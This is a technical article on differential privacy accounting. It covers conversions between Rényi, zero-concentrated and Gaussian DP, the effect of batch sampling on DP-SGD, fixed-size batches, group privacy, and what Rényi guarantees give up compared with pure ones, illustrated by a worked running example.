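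For every point on the boundary of the intersection, the proof constructs a mechanism that outputs a single bit with the two error rates at that point. This is a form of randomised response in which the error rates for the two true values may differ. Because the mechanism has only two outputs, its Rényi divergences equal those of the attacker's bit, which satisfy the bound at every order. An attacker can therefore achieve these error rates against a mechanism that meets the bound, so a conversion that excluded the point would be wrong.

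In the running comparison, the worst-case mechanism outputs a flag with probability 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ on D and 9.86 × 10⁻⁶ on D′. Its Rényi curve touches the line 0.125α near order 9.6 and lies below it elsewhere, so the line alone cannot rule out this mechanism. At ε = 1.99, the mechanism needs a δ of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target of 10⁻⁵. Converting the line to (1.99, 10⁻⁵) would therefore give a false guarantee for this mechanism. The smallest ε that the line supports at the target δ is 2.17.

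The 100 Gaussian releases are slightly safer than this mechanism. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 9.86 × 10⁻⁶ would detect a present record with probability 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the Gaussian releases, compared with 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ from the flag.

The curve loses this difference because each R(α) is only an upper bound on the divergence at order α. An engineer who knew that the divergence was exactly 0.125α at every order could conclude that the privacy loss is normally distributed and that ε = 1.99. But the accountant's totals also cover mechanisms that reach the bound at only one order. Accountants that track the whole distribution of the privacy loss avoid the conversion.

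Riess and colleagues start the intersection at order 0.5, although RDP normally uses only orders above 1. The orders between 0.5 and 1 exclude some pairs of error rates that the higher orders allow, even for Gaussian noise. Orders below 0.5 add nothing, because a divergence of order α from D to D′ is a fixed multiple of the divergence of order 1 − α from D′ to D. The extra orders may not help when δ is tiny, because the flag mechanism satisfies their bounds too, so ε stays at 2.17. They matter more to someone who wants the whole curve of error rates.

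The conversion loses nothing for ordinary randomised response with equal error rates, where the intersection matches the true error rates exactly. The intersection remains loose for Gaussian noise, which private training relies on.

### From zCDP to Gaussian differential privacy

Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) also describes the two error rates, but with a single number. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if every attack on it has error rates at least as bad as those of the best test for telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1). The 100 releases have μ = 10/20 = 0.5. A μ-GDP mechanism also satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, which is 0.125 here. Both numbers are exact for Gaussian noise.

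The reverse conversion was missing until recently. Ted's *Converters between differential privacy variants*, a page of online calculators, lists it as one that should exist but that the author could not find in the literature. Some other conversions on that list cannot exist, namely those from (ε, δ)-DP with a positive δ to zCDP or GDP, and from zCDP to pure differential privacy.

Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, supplied the missing formula. Given ρ, first find the number t that solves

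ρ = t · (e^t − 1)/(e^t + 1).

The smallest μ that holds for every ρ-zCDP mechanism is then

μ = 2Φ⁻¹( 1/(1 + e^(−t)) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

Here t is the ε of a randomised response whose zCDP parameter is exactly ρ, and 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the probability that it outputs the true answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this mechanism is the worst case. For ρ = 0.125, t is 0.505 and the output is true 62.4% of the time, so an attacker who believes it has false-positive and false-negative rates of 37.6% each. A normal distribution must be shifted by μ = 0.63 to make both error rates that low. With μ = 0.5, as in the actual releases, an attacker whose two error rates are equal can get them no lower than 40.1%.

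Converting from GDP to zCDP and back therefore raises μ from 0.5 to 0.63. In general, the round trip multiplies μ by a factor between √(π/2), or about 1.25, and 2. The factor is near the lower bound when ρ is small and approaches the upper bound as ρ grows. The two definitions are thus equivalent up to a constant, which is useful for theorems about how much privacy reduces accuracy, but the constant matters to an engineer who needs a specific ε.

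Converting to GDP first also gives a loose (ε, δ) pair. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.63 gives an ε of about 2.6, which is worse than even the standard Rényi rule gives. A single Gaussian curve has to cover the worst case, where both error rates are 37.6%, so it overstates the privacy loss at the very small false-positive rates that matter for δ = 10⁻⁵.

For an (ε, δ) pair, the engineer should add up the Rényi bounds first and convert once. For GDP, however, Chen and colleagues prove that converting each release first gives a smaller μ, because the squares of the μ values add up and the square of the converted μ grows faster than linearly in ρ. With σ = 20, the difference is negligible for 100 releases, where converting first gives 0.627 and converting the total gives 0.630. For 10,000 releases, the true μ is 5, converting first gives 6.27, and converting the total gives 8.96. The last figure is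 larger because a total ρ of 12.5 could come from one very revealing randomised response. The 10,000 separate bounds of 0.00125 rule that out, and many small randomised responses together behave almost like Gaussian noise.

All of this requires a bound at every order. A bound at one finite order does not in general imply μ-GDP for any finite μ, because it allows the privacy loss to have an exponential tail, while GDP requires a Gaussian tail.

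For some mechanisms, deriving a GDP guarantee directly gives a tighter bound than going through zCDP. For example, the exponential mechanism's privacy loss for any two adjacent datasets lies within an interval of some width w. Chen and colleagues show that this alone implies GDP with μ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−w/2))). For w = 5, this formula gives μ = 2.87. Computing the best zCDP bound for such mechanisms and then converting it to GDP gives μ = 3.11, even though each step is the best possible on its own.

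## How does random batch sampling enter the account?

The releases in the previous section used all of the data, but a step of DP-SGD uses only a random batch. Sampling makes the step's Rényi bound far smaller. In the running example, each image has a 1% chance of entering a batch, which reduces the per-step bound at order 2 from 0.0625 to about 0.0000064. If every step used all 50,000 images with the same σ of 4, the total ε for 10,000 steps would be about 432.

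### A record that is usually absent

Suppose dataset D contains Alice's record, D′ is the same dataset without it, and some output is three times as likely when her record is in the batch as when it is not. If every batch drawn from D contained her record, this output would have a privacy loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. If each record is instead sampled with probability q = 0.01, hers is absent from 99% of batches on average. The output is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 times as likely on D as on D′, so its privacy loss falls to ln 1.02, or about 0.02.

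Sampling shrinks small losses roughly in proportion to q. At low orders, R(α) is on the scale of the variance of the loss, so it shrinks in proportion to q². With q = 0.01, 10,000 sampled steps together have about the same Rényi bound at low orders as one step on all the data. The final ε grows roughly with the square root of R(α), so halving q roughly halves ε.

This gain depends on keeping the batches secret. If an attacker knew that Alice's record was in a certain batch, the full Gaussian curve would apply to that step.

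Accountants could already account for sampling with (ε, δ) pairs. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2020) gives the rule that a mechanism satisfying (ε, δ) on the batch satisfies (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ) on the whole dataset. But composing the resulting pairs has the problems described earlier, which Abadi and colleagues avoided by calculating the moments of the sampled Gaussian loss directly.

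Abadi and colleagues' calculation let them train neural networks with a single-digit ε. By their measure, an earlier system for private deep learning had a total ε of several thousand per participant on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its designers had stated the privacy loss for each parameter instead of for the whole model. Abadi and colleagues reached 95% test accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, they reached 67% at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. For CIFAR-10, they used layers pretrained on other images, which they treated as public.

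### From a million dimensions to one

The standard derivation assumes that each example enters the batch independently with probability q, which researchers call Poisson sampling, and that adjacent datasets differ by one added or removed record. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduce the problem to a single number:

1. Fix which of the other examples are in the batch. On D′, the output is then Gaussian noise around the sum of their clipped gradients. On D, it has the same distribution with probability 1 − q, and with probability q the centre moves by Alice's clipped gradient.
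2. The other examples enter the batch with the same probabilities on both datasets. Averaging over their choices cannot make the divergence larger than it is for the worst choice, so it is enough to bound that one.
3. Rotate the axes so that Alice's gradient lies along one of them. The noise on all the other axes is the same for D and D′ and reveals nothing.
4. Assume that her gradient has the full length C. A shorter one is equivalent to a full-length one with more noise, so it reveals less.

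In units of C, what remains is to compare a mixture, (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²), with plain noise, N(0, σ²).

### The bound at whole-number orders

Write r for the density of N(1, σ²) divided by that of N(0, σ²) at the same output. The mixture's density divided by that of the plain noise is then 1 − q + qr, and the definition of the Rényi divergence gives

e^((α−1)R(α)) = E[(1 − q + qr)^α],

where the average is over outputs drawn from N(0, σ²). If α is a whole number, the binomial theorem expands the power into α + 1 terms, each containing some power r^k. The curve of unsampled Gaussian noise already supplies their averages. Its divergence of order k is k/(2σ²), so the average of r^k is e^((k−1)k/(2σ²)). Therefore

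R(α) = ln( Σ_k C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^((k²−k)/(2σ²)) ) / (α − 1),

where k runs from 0 to α and C(α, k) is the binomial coefficient, not the clipping norm.

Order 2 is easy to work out by hand. For q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the three terms are:

- k = 0: 0.99² = 0.9801
- k = 1: 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198
- k = 2: 0.01² × e^(1/16) = 0.00010645

The terms add up to 1.00000645. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 = 1 gives R(2) = 6.45 × 10⁻⁶. Without the noise-dependent factor e^(1/σ²) in the last term, the sum would be exactly 1 and the step would reveal nothing. In general, R(2) = ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), which shows the factor q².

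A similar formula holds at higher orders when q is small. Write the ratio as 1 + q(r − 1) and expand it in powers of q. The first-order term vanishes because r has an average of 1. The second-order term is α(α − 1)/2 · q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), and dividing by α − 1 leaves

R(α) ≈ (α/2) · q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1).

This covers the divergence from D to D′, but RDP also requires a bound on the reverse. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang prove that the reverse divergence is never larger. The reason is clearest at high orders. Plain noise is never more than 1/(1 − q) times as likely as the mixture, so the loss in the reverse direction cannot exceed about 0.01 here, while the loss from D to D′ has no upper limit.

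### The running example, completed

The small-q formula gives 3.22 × 10⁻⁶ · α per step, or 0.032α for all 10,000 steps. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and the standard conversion, the best order is about 20 and ε is 1.25. The full sum is slightly larger:

| Order α | R(α), one step | R(α), 10,000 steps | ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 | 11.51 | 11.58 |
| 10 | 3.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
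| 20 | 6.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.05 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.15 | 0.18 | 2.33 |

Abadi and colleagues reported the minimum of 1.26. The later, tighter conversion rule gives 1.04 at order 17 for the same training run.

For 400 passes over the data instead of 100, Abadi and colleagues reported an ε of 2.55, and the sum gives 2.58. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore doubles ε, as expected if ε grows with √T.

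They compared these results with the advanced composition theorem, which they call strong composition:

| Passes over the data | Moments accountant | Strong composition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 9.34 |
| 400 | 2.55 | 24.22 |

The figures for strong composition are probably too low. Multiplying each step's textbook ε by q before composing gives 9.36 and 24.28, almost exactly the published numbers, but multiplying by q only approximates the sampling rule. For 100 passes, the textbook ε on the batch is 1.46. Under the exact rule, this becomes 0.032 per step instead of 0.015, and the total rises to about 27. Using the exact Gaussian ε for each batch, which is 1.22, still gives a total of about 17. The moments accountant's advantage is therefore larger than in the published comparison.

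### What the theorem saves

Abadi and colleagues also proved how the required noise scales. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε below c₁q²T, DP-SGD satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if

σ ≥ c₂ · q · √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To see what this saves, choose σ so that each step satisfies (ε, δ) on its batch. Sampling improves this to roughly (qε, qδ) on the whole dataset. Ignoring constants, T steps then have these totals:

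| Method | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition | qε · √(T ln(1/δ)) | qTδ |
| Moments accountant | qε · √T | δ |

The first saving reduces ε by a factor of √ln(1/δ), or 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because the accounting includes the margin for rare losses once instead of twice. The second reduces δ by a factor of qT, or 100 in the running example.

The proof uses a bound on the moments that holds only if q is below 1/(16σ), and only up to order 1 + σ² ln(1/(qσ)), which is about 52 for the running example. A short run with a large ε could need a higher order, so the condition that ε must be below c₁q²T keeps the best order low. The bound also contains an error term with an unspecified constant, so an engineer cannot calculate a number from it. Abadi and colleagues therefore used software to calculate the moments by numerical integration, in both directions, and found that orders up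 to 33 were enough.

Mironov and colleagues made this calculation more general and more reliable. The terms of the sum have exact formulas, whereas numerical integration is awkward because the integrand varies enormously over the real line. They also extended the sum to fractional orders, where the binomial expansion has infinitely many terms. This series converges only if one of the two parts, 1 − q and qr, is smaller than the other, so they split the outputs at the point where the parts are equal and expanded in powers of the smaller part on each side. Each term is then the area under part of a normal curve.

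Fractional orders hardly change the running example, but they help with weaker guarantees. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is below 3 once ε exceeds about 14, and there are few whole-number orders to choose from in that range. Mironov and colleagues released the calculation as open-source code in Google's TensorFlow Privacy library.

They also proved a simple formula with explicit constants, R(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ², for q up to 1/5, σ of at least 4 and sufficiently low orders. In the running example, it holds up to about order 14 and gives a total of 0.125α, so ε is 2.52. Its values are about four times the exact Rényi bound, which doubles ε. The formula is useful for proofs and quick checks, but an engineer who used it to set the noise would add about twice as much as necessary.

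### Where the sampling gain disappears

The small-q formula fails abruptly at high orders. The table compares it with the full sum for one step at q = 0.01 and σ = 4.

| Order α | No sampling | Small-q formula | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.000064 | 0.000065 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.00021 | 0.00022 |
| 145 | 4.53 | 0.00047 | 0.00052 |
| 150 | 4.69 | 0.00048 | 0.061 |
| 200 | 6.25 | 0.00064 | 1.62 |

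Between orders 145 and 150, the bound grows by a factor of more than 100 because of the last term of the sum, q^α · e^((α²−α)/(2σ²)). The first factor shrinks exponentially with α, but the second grows exponentially with α². The term exceeds 1 once α is above 1 + 2σ² ln(1/q), which is 148 here. Beyond that order, sampling only subtracts about ln(1/q), or 4.6, from the unsampled curve, rather than dividing the bound by thousands. This reduction becomes smaller relative to the curve as the curve rises.

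Rényi divergence at high orders depends on extreme outputs, and sampling cannot hide a record when the output is extreme enough. If 1% of batches contain Alice's record and σ = 4, an output above 74 is more likely to have come from a batch with her record than from one without it. Such an output is more than 18 standard deviations from the mean of either kind of batch, so it will never occur in practice. Accounting at order 20 can leave these outputs out, but zCDP has to include them because its bound must hold at every order above 1.

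With less noise, the small-q formula fails at orders low enough to affect the reported ε. For σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the last term exceeds 1 above order 10. Over 1,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε = 2.08 at a best order of 12.6, while the full sum gives ε = 2.54 at order 8. Reporting 2.08 would therefore claim a stronger guarantee than the accounting establishes. An output above 5.1 now suggests that the batch contained Alice's record, and the chance that a batch with her record produces such an output at some point in the run is about 2 in 10,000, or twenty times δ.

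Wang and colleagues found a similar change for sampled mechanisms in general. Their bound stops scaling as q² near the order where qα · e^(R(α)) = 1, with R(α) taken from the unsampled mechanism. For q = 0.01 and σ = 4 this is about order 34, which is cautious for Poisson sampling, where the full sum follows the simple formula up to about order 145. Mechanisms that satisfy pure differential privacy do better at high orders because their divergence stays bounded. For Laplace noise with ε = 0.25, the maximum after sampling at q = 0.01 is only about 0.003.

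### Batches of fixed size

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but most training software works best with a fixed number of examples. Fixing the batch size changes the account because a new record can then enter a batch only by replacing another example.

Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*, explain the effect by how far the gradient sum can move. Adding one clipped gradient to a Poisson batch moves the sum by at most C, but replacing one gradient with another can move it by up to 2C, when both have length C and point in opposite directions. Doubling the distance quadruples the Rényi divergence, so ε roughly doubles.

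Replacement adjacency has the same effect on Poisson batches, because one gradient replaces another whenever the record is in the batch. With fixed-size batches, one gradient replaces another under both kinds of adjacency, and the leading term is the same. The table gives this term for small q and large σ, along with the ε it implies for the running example under the standard conversion.

| Batches | Adjacency | Leading term of R(α) | ε |
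|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Add or remove | q²α/(2σ²) | 1.23 |
| Poisson | Replace | 2q²α/σ² | 2.52 |
| Fixed size | Add or remove | 2q²α/σ² | 2.52 |
| Fixed size, Birrell and colleagues | Replace | 2q²α/σ² | 2.52 |
| Fixed size, Wang and colleagues | Replace | 8q²α/σ² | 5.30 |

The complete bounds are somewhat higher. For fixed-size batches and added or removed records, the complete bound is the sum derived above with σ replaced by σ/2, which gives an ε of 2.74.

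The last two rows describe the same training procedure and differ only because of the proofs. Wang and colleagues wanted a theorem for any mechanism with a known Rényi curve, including Laplace noise and randomised response. They expand the divergence in powers of the difference between the two output distributions. Sampling multiplies the j-th term by q^j, and the unsampled mechanism's Rényi bound at order j limits the rest of the term. Because the theorem uses only the mechanism's curve, its bound is looser by a constant factor. Birrell and colleagues treat only Gaussian noise, calculate the leading term directly and bound the remainder explicitly. Their result is about four times smaller and close to Wang and colleagues' lower bound.

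Birrell and colleagues conclude that fixed-size batches are often the better choice. In their test on CIFAR-10, fixed-size batches used a steady 14.8 GB of memory, while Poisson batches in Opacus, Meta's library for private training, needed between 8 and 23 GB. Over five runs with the same σ, average accuracy after 250 epochs was 63.9% with fixed-size batches and 61.6% with Poisson batches. They suggest that fixed-size batches give less variable gradients, but they tested this on one small network. The privacy comparison depends on the definition of adjacency. Under replacement adjacency, the two methods have almost the same ε, with a slight advantage for Poisson sampling. Under add/remove adjacency, Poisson sampling roughly halves ε, which would allow about half the noise.

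All these fixed-size results assume that the program draws a fresh batch at every step and that no example appears twice in a batch. If the program draws with replacement, one record can enter the same batch several times and overwhelm the noise. Birrell and colleagues prove that the divergence then rises steeply above a certain order, and that this order falls as batches grow. If the program instead shuffles the data once per epoch and cuts it into batches, neither the Poisson sum nor the fixed-size bounds apply.

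### Finding σ from a target ε

Engineers usually start with a target ε and need the smallest σ that meets it. No simple formula gives σ exactly, but ε always falls as σ rises, so a search works:

1. Fix δ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T, the kind of batch and the kind of adjacency.
2. Make a first guess. For Poisson sampling with added or removed records, the small-q formula gives σ ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/ε.
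3. Compute the total ε for this σ with the Rényi account, using the best order.
4. If this ε is above the target, raise σ. If it is below, lower σ. Once one value is too low and another is high enough, test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the target.
5. Stop when the interval is narrow enough and use its upper end, so that rounding does not break the guarantee.

For step 3, Wang and colleagues show that ε has a single minimum as the order varies. Software can therefore find the best order by repeated doubling and halving, without a fixed list of orders. Their open-source package, autodp, stores each curve as a function and evaluates it only when needed.

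With the running example's settings and a target of ε = 2, the first guess for σ is 2.40. The standard conversion requires 2.62, while the tighter one requires 2.28, which is 13% less noise for the same guarantee.

The first guess for σ can be far too low when little noise is needed. For the 1,000-step run with σ = 1 and ε = 2.54, the guess would be 0.60, because it uses the small-q formula at orders where that formula fails. An engineer should therefore train only with a σ that has passed step 3.

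## What protection is given up when a Rényi guarantee replaces a pure one?

An engineer who has found σ this way can report a Rényi curve or an (ε, δ) pair, but no finite pure ε. Pure differential privacy limits how much any output can reveal about a person whose record is in the training data, whereas a Rényi bound limits an average over all outputs, so a few rare ones may reveal much more.

### The risk of a bad outcome

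Mironov considers a person who fears some harm from a data release and could withhold their record. Suppose the harm is that an insurer turns them down, and let S be the set of outputs that would lead the insurer to do so. Let P(S) be the probability of S with the record in the data and Q(S) the probability without it. Under pure ε-DP, P(S) lies between e^(−ε) times Q(S) and e^ε times Q(S), whatever the value of Q(S).

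The Rényi version of this limit is the curve that Balle and colleagues used for an attacker's two error rates. Whether the output lies in S is a single bit, just as the attacker's guess was. Putting P(S) in place of the detection rate and Q(S) in place of the false-positive rate gives

P(S) ≤ (e^(R(α)) · Q(S))^((α−1)/α).

Swapping the two datasets gives the lower limit, P(S) ≥ e^(−R(α)) · Q(S)^(α/(α−1)). The table compares Mironov's figures for R(10) = 0.1 with the limits under pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1.

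| Probability without the record | With the record, pure ε = 0.1 | With the record, R(10) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.452 to 0.553 | 0.419 to 0.586 |
| 0.001 | 0.00090 to 0.00111 | 0.00042 to 0.00218 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.195 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ |

Under the Rényi bound, a 50% chance of harm can grow by 17%, or nearly nine percentage points. A one-in-a-million chance can more than quadruple, though this adds only about three in a million. To know what the bound means for them, a person therefore has to estimate how likely the harm was without their record. Mironov calls this kind of guarantee "conceptually weaker and more onerous in application" than the pure one.

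Some of the extra width comes from using a single order. Suppose the Rényi curve is 0.01α at every order, as it is for Gaussian noise with σ of about 7.1. The best order for the one-in-a-million event is then about 37, and the largest increase in probability that the guarantee allows falls from a factor of 4.36 to 2.08. Gaussian noise at this level can actually produce a factor of 1.99, so almost all of the remaining weakness is real. This factor grows without limit as events become rarer.

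An (ε, δ) guarantee is weaker still for events less likely than δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, it allows a one-in-a-million event to become more than ten times as likely, whatever ε is.

### The change in an observer's odds

Now suppose an attacker knows every other record and is trying to decide between D and D′. By Bayes' rule, each output multiplies the attacker's odds in favour of D by B = P/Q, which is e^L, where L is the privacy loss. Pure differential privacy keeps B at or below e^ε on every run. A Rényi bound limits only a moment of B, the average of B^(α−1). With t = ln β, the tail bound that Markov's inequality gave for the privacy loss becomes a limit on the change in the odds:

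P[B > β] ≤ e^((α−1)R(α)) / β^(α−1).

Mironov's paper gives the right side as e^(R(α))/β^(1/(α−1)), which is correct only at α = 2. At α = 10 with R = 0.1 and β = 2, that version gives a useless limit of 1.02, while the bound above gives 0.0048.

An attacker's odds therefore more than double in at most 0.5% of runs, and grow more than tenfold in at most 2.5 runs in a billion. Under pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1, they never grow by more than 10.5%. In the running example of DP-SGD, the total Rényi bound at order 20 is about 0.65. The probability that the odds more than triple, which would raise a 50% belief above 75%, is then at most 2 in 10,000. The probability of a tenfold increase is below 10⁻¹³.

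As the smoking example showed, neither definition limits what an attacker can learn about a person from everyone else's data. To exclude such learning, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) compares the belief an attacker could form from the real release with the belief they could form from a release computed with the person's record replaced.

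### Certain exposure

If S cannot happen without the person's record, then Q(S) = 0, and the event bound gives P(S) = 0 as well. So no output can prove that the record was in the data. This holds as long as R(α) is finite at some order α above 1, however large R(α) is.

An (ε, δ) guarantee allows such proof with probability up to δ, as in the earlier example of a mechanism that publishes each person's record with probability δ. Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misread δ as a limit on the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε, but that probability can be larger than δ.

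Mironov writes that RDP never allows a total breach, even with very weak parameters. That is literally true, but a guarantee that covers only a low order can allow a breach that is nearly total. With R(2) = 0.1, a mechanism could raise a flag in one run in a million that multiplies an attacker's odds by about 105,000, taking the attacker from 50% to 99.999% sure. With R(10) = 0.1, an equally rare flag could multiply the odds by at most 4.8, which would leave the same attacker 83% sure. Protection against near-certain exposure therefore requires a bound at a high order.

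### Pure guarantees convert to Rényi ones, but not back

Every pure guarantee implies a Rényi curve. Bun and Steinke showed in 2016 that ε-DP implies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Steinke (2024), in *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*, found the smallest ρ that works for every ε-DP mechanism:

ρ = ε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε · tanh(ε/2).

The proof uses the fact that the ratio P/Q lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε at every output and has an average of 1 over Q. The Rényi divergence depends on the average of (P/Q)^α, and (P/Q)^α is a convex function of the ratio. Because the average ratio is fixed, the divergence is largest when the ratio takes only its two extreme values, as it does in randomised response, so no other ε-DP mechanism has a higher Rényi curve at any order. The height of randomised response's curve divided by α is greatest as α approaches 1, where it equals the mechanism's average privacy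 loss, given by the formula above.

Other pure mechanisms have a smaller ρ at the same ε. Harrison and Manurangsi proved in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* that the exact ρ for Laplace noise is ε + e^(−ε) − 1, which is again the average privacy loss. The table uses their formulas at ε = 1.

| Mechanism with pure ε = 1 | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| Randomised response with two answers (the worst case) | 0.462 |
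| Laplace noise | 0.368 |
| Randomised response with six answers | 0.223 |
| Worst mechanism whose losses lie within an interval of width 1 | 0.123 |

The last row covers a suitably scaled exponential mechanism. The older rule gives 0.5 for all four.

A zCDP guarantee can't be converted back to a pure one, because Gaussian noise satisfies zCDP but no finite pure ε. Gaussian noise with σ = 1.04 has ρ = 0.462, the same as randomised response at ε = 1, but its privacy loss exceeds 1 in 29% of runs and 3 in 0.4% of runs. Lowering ρ doesn't help, because enough Gaussian noise satisfies any positive ρ. Rényi bounds at any set of finite orders can't be converted either, for the same reason. An accountant can preserve a pure guarantee only by also recording the bound at order ∞, which is finite if every release satisfies pure differential privacy.

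The noise that the US Census Bureau added to its 2020 redistricting data shows how much the difference can matter. It satisfies zCDP with ρ = 2.63, the same ρ as randomised response at ε = 2.93. Kifer and colleagues asked how often a test could detect that one person's record had been replaced. The table shows the detection rates at three false-positive rates, with the pure limits calculated from their formula.

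| False-positive rate | Limit under pure ε = 2.93 | Limit under ρ = 2.63 | Best test against the actual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 70% | 49% |
| 5% | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | 95% | 96% | 84% |

The pure guarantee is much stronger against an attacker who accepts only 1% false positives. At 5% and 10%, the two guarantees set nearly the same limits, and the Bureau's noise protects better than either guarantee requires.

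### Groups of people

One person may have several records, and members of a family may have similar ones, so a guarantee for a single record may not be enough. A pure differential privacy guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, while a zCDP guarantee of ρ becomes k²ρ, as Bun and Steinke proved. The k² factor is exact for Gaussian noise, whose divergence grows with the square of the distance between the true answers.

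The zCDP bound grows with the square of the group size, but this matters little for small groups. A mechanism with pure ε = 0.1 has a ρ of at most 0.005. For a family of four, the pure rule gives ε = 0.4, which implies a ρ of about 0.08, and the zCDP rule gives the same 0.08. For a group of 100, however, the pure rule limits the privacy loss to 10 on every run, while the zCDP rule limits only the average loss, to 50.

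Both rules still give meaningful bounds for large groups, whereas an (ε, δ) guarantee soon becomes useless as the group grows. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group rule for (ε, δ) pairs gives a δ above 1 for ten records, which guarantees nothing.

DP-SGD with random batches has good Rényi bounds only over a limited range of orders, so the zCDP rule does not suit it. Mironov's rule works here, and it halves the order and triples the bound each time the group doubles in size. In the running example, the total Rényi bound of 0.65 at order 20 for one image becomes 1.96 at order 10 for two images and 5.9 at order 5 for four. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard conversion gives ε = 1.26 for one image, 3.24 for two and 8.8 for four.

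### Group privacy and accuracy

Strong protection for groups makes it harder to publish accurate statistics, because a statistic describes a large group. Suppose n people each answer d yes/no questions, and a mechanism publishes the share of yeses for each question. The L1 sensitivity is d/n, which is much larger than the L2 sensitivity of √d/n.

With 10,000 questions and ε = 1, the dataset must include about 1.4 million people for Laplace noise to have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.462, the value that pure ε = 1 implies in the worst case, about 10,400 people are enough.

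A better pure mechanism could not close this gap. Bun and Steinke use a dataset in which all n people give the same answers, chosen by d coin flips. Any accurate mechanism must reveal most of those flips, so the information in its output must grow in proportion to d. The average privacy loss for all n people as a group limits this information to nε under pure differential privacy and n²ρ under zCDP. Up to constants, n must therefore be at least d/ε in the first case and √(d/ρ) in the second, and the two kinds of noise achieve these sizes.

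Bun and Steinke also show that quadratically more data is always enough to recover a pure guarantee for this kind of task. Suppose a zCDP mechanism with ρ = a² answers a set of such questions from n records with an average worst error of a. They construct a new mechanism with pure ε = a and an error of at most 10a, but it needs 5n² records, or 5 million when n is 1,000. The construction does not give the original mechanism a pure guarantee.

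### What attacks found at equal ε

Early experiments seemed to show that Rényi accounting weakens privacy in practice. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) trained models on 10,000 records and used four methods to set the noise: plain addition of ε, advanced composition, zCDP and RDP. They then ran membership inference attacks, one of which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low.

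The table shows their results for logistic regression on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The accuracy loss is relative to a model trained without privacy. The last column counts the training records that the attack exposed at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Accounting method | ε | Accuracy loss | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Advanced composition | 10 | 87% | 0 |
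| zCDP | 10 | 47% | 137 |
| RDP | 10 | 9% | 329 |
| zCDP | 100 | 8% | 362 |
| Plain addition | 500 | 10% | 328 |
| No privacy | – | 0% | 704 |

Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would name about 500 members, so it is unclear how these counts relate to chance. The counts can still be compared between rows.

At ε = 10, models trained with tighter accounting leaked more. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that relaxed definitions preserve accuracy by adding less noise, which reduces privacy. But plain addition at ε = 500 and RDP at ε = 10 gave nearly the same accuracy and exposed nearly the same number of records. Leakage depended on the amount of noise, and the accounting method determined which ε the engineer could report for it. Plain addition at ε = 10 looked safe because it added far more noise than that ε requires, and the resulting model was almost useless.

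The experiment also fixed δ at 10⁻⁵, so it compared accounting methods more than it compared pure and Rényi guarantees. Jayaraman and Evans note that they tried only a few attacks and that later ones may recover more. Audits of trained models now use stronger attacks.

Even when the accounting is exact, comparisons at equal ε are also flawed because a single (ε, δ) pair describes a mechanism poorly. In *Beyond the Calibration Point*, Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) measure the most extra risk a person could face when an engineer chooses one mechanism over another with the same pair. They report that common ways of setting up DP-SGD often result in high extra risk.

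A mechanism with a pure guarantee can reveal more than one with only a Rényi guarantee. Gaussian noise with σ = 4 satisfies ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and so does randomised response with pure ε = 0.93. An attacker's detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by up to 43 percentage points against randomised response, but by at most 10 against the Gaussian noise. Randomised response reveals more because its privacy loss, though never above 0.93, equals 0.93 in most runs.

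### The case for keeping the pure definition

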